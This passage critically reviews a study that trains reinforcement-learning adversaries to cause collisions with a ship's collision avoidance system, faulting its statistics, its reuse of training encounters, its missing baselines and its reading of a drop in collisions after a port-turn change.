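Proximal policy optimization is a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. Soft actor-critic reuses stored experience and adds a bonus to the reward for varied choices.

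Sitorus and colleagues see the result as evidence that memory helps, but the gap of 1.6 collisions is smaller than its standard error of about 2.4. The solver with memory gave steadier results, though five trainings are too few to be sure of that either. Memory may matter little here because the solver's inputs already include almost everything relevant about the ships' motion. They leave out two things that the reward depends on, the number of waypoints used so far and the previous angle, but a tester could add both.

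The comparison does not include tree search. If wind and current are the same in every run, repeating the same waypoints from the start would recreate the same situation without any seeds. With three possible angles at each of ten decisions, an encounter has 59,049 paths, not counting leg length. Each training run used about 15,000 simulations per encounter, so a tree search could have explored a good part of these paths with the same number of simulations.

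### The same hundred encounters

These scores all come from the 100 encounters used in training. Sitorus and colleagues say the solver generalises across encounters, but they did not test it on new ones. After about 15,000 attempts at each encounter, a network could score well by learning each one individually. Sitorus and colleagues also do not report how often the tested ship collides when the adversaries keep to their straight routes or choose waypoints at random, so the table doesn't show how many collisions the training added.

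The first network with memory caused 68 collisions. After training for another four million decisions, beyond the original ten million, it caused 70. Separate training runs of the same solver differ by as much, so the increase is weak evidence that the extra training helped.

Next, Sitorus and colleagues changed the collision avoidance system to turn to port instead of starboard, and the same network caused only 19 collisions. They trained the network for another ten million decisions, choosing one of the two versions of the system at random for each run, and it then caused 55 collisions. This took as many decisions as the original training, and they did not train a new network on the port version for comparison, so it is unclear whether the earlier training helped.

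The drop to 19 happened because the network had learned where a ship that turns to starboard ends up, not because turning to port is safer. The two ships are mirror images, so if a tester mirrored the encounters and the network's inputs and outputs, the original network would cause about as many collisions as before, apart from any effect of wind and current. An engineer who reused an old solver after a software update could easily mistake this kind of drop for a safety improvement. Müller and colleagues note that learned falsifiers need separate training for each system. A fair comparison of two versions would give each one its own solver and the same number of runs.
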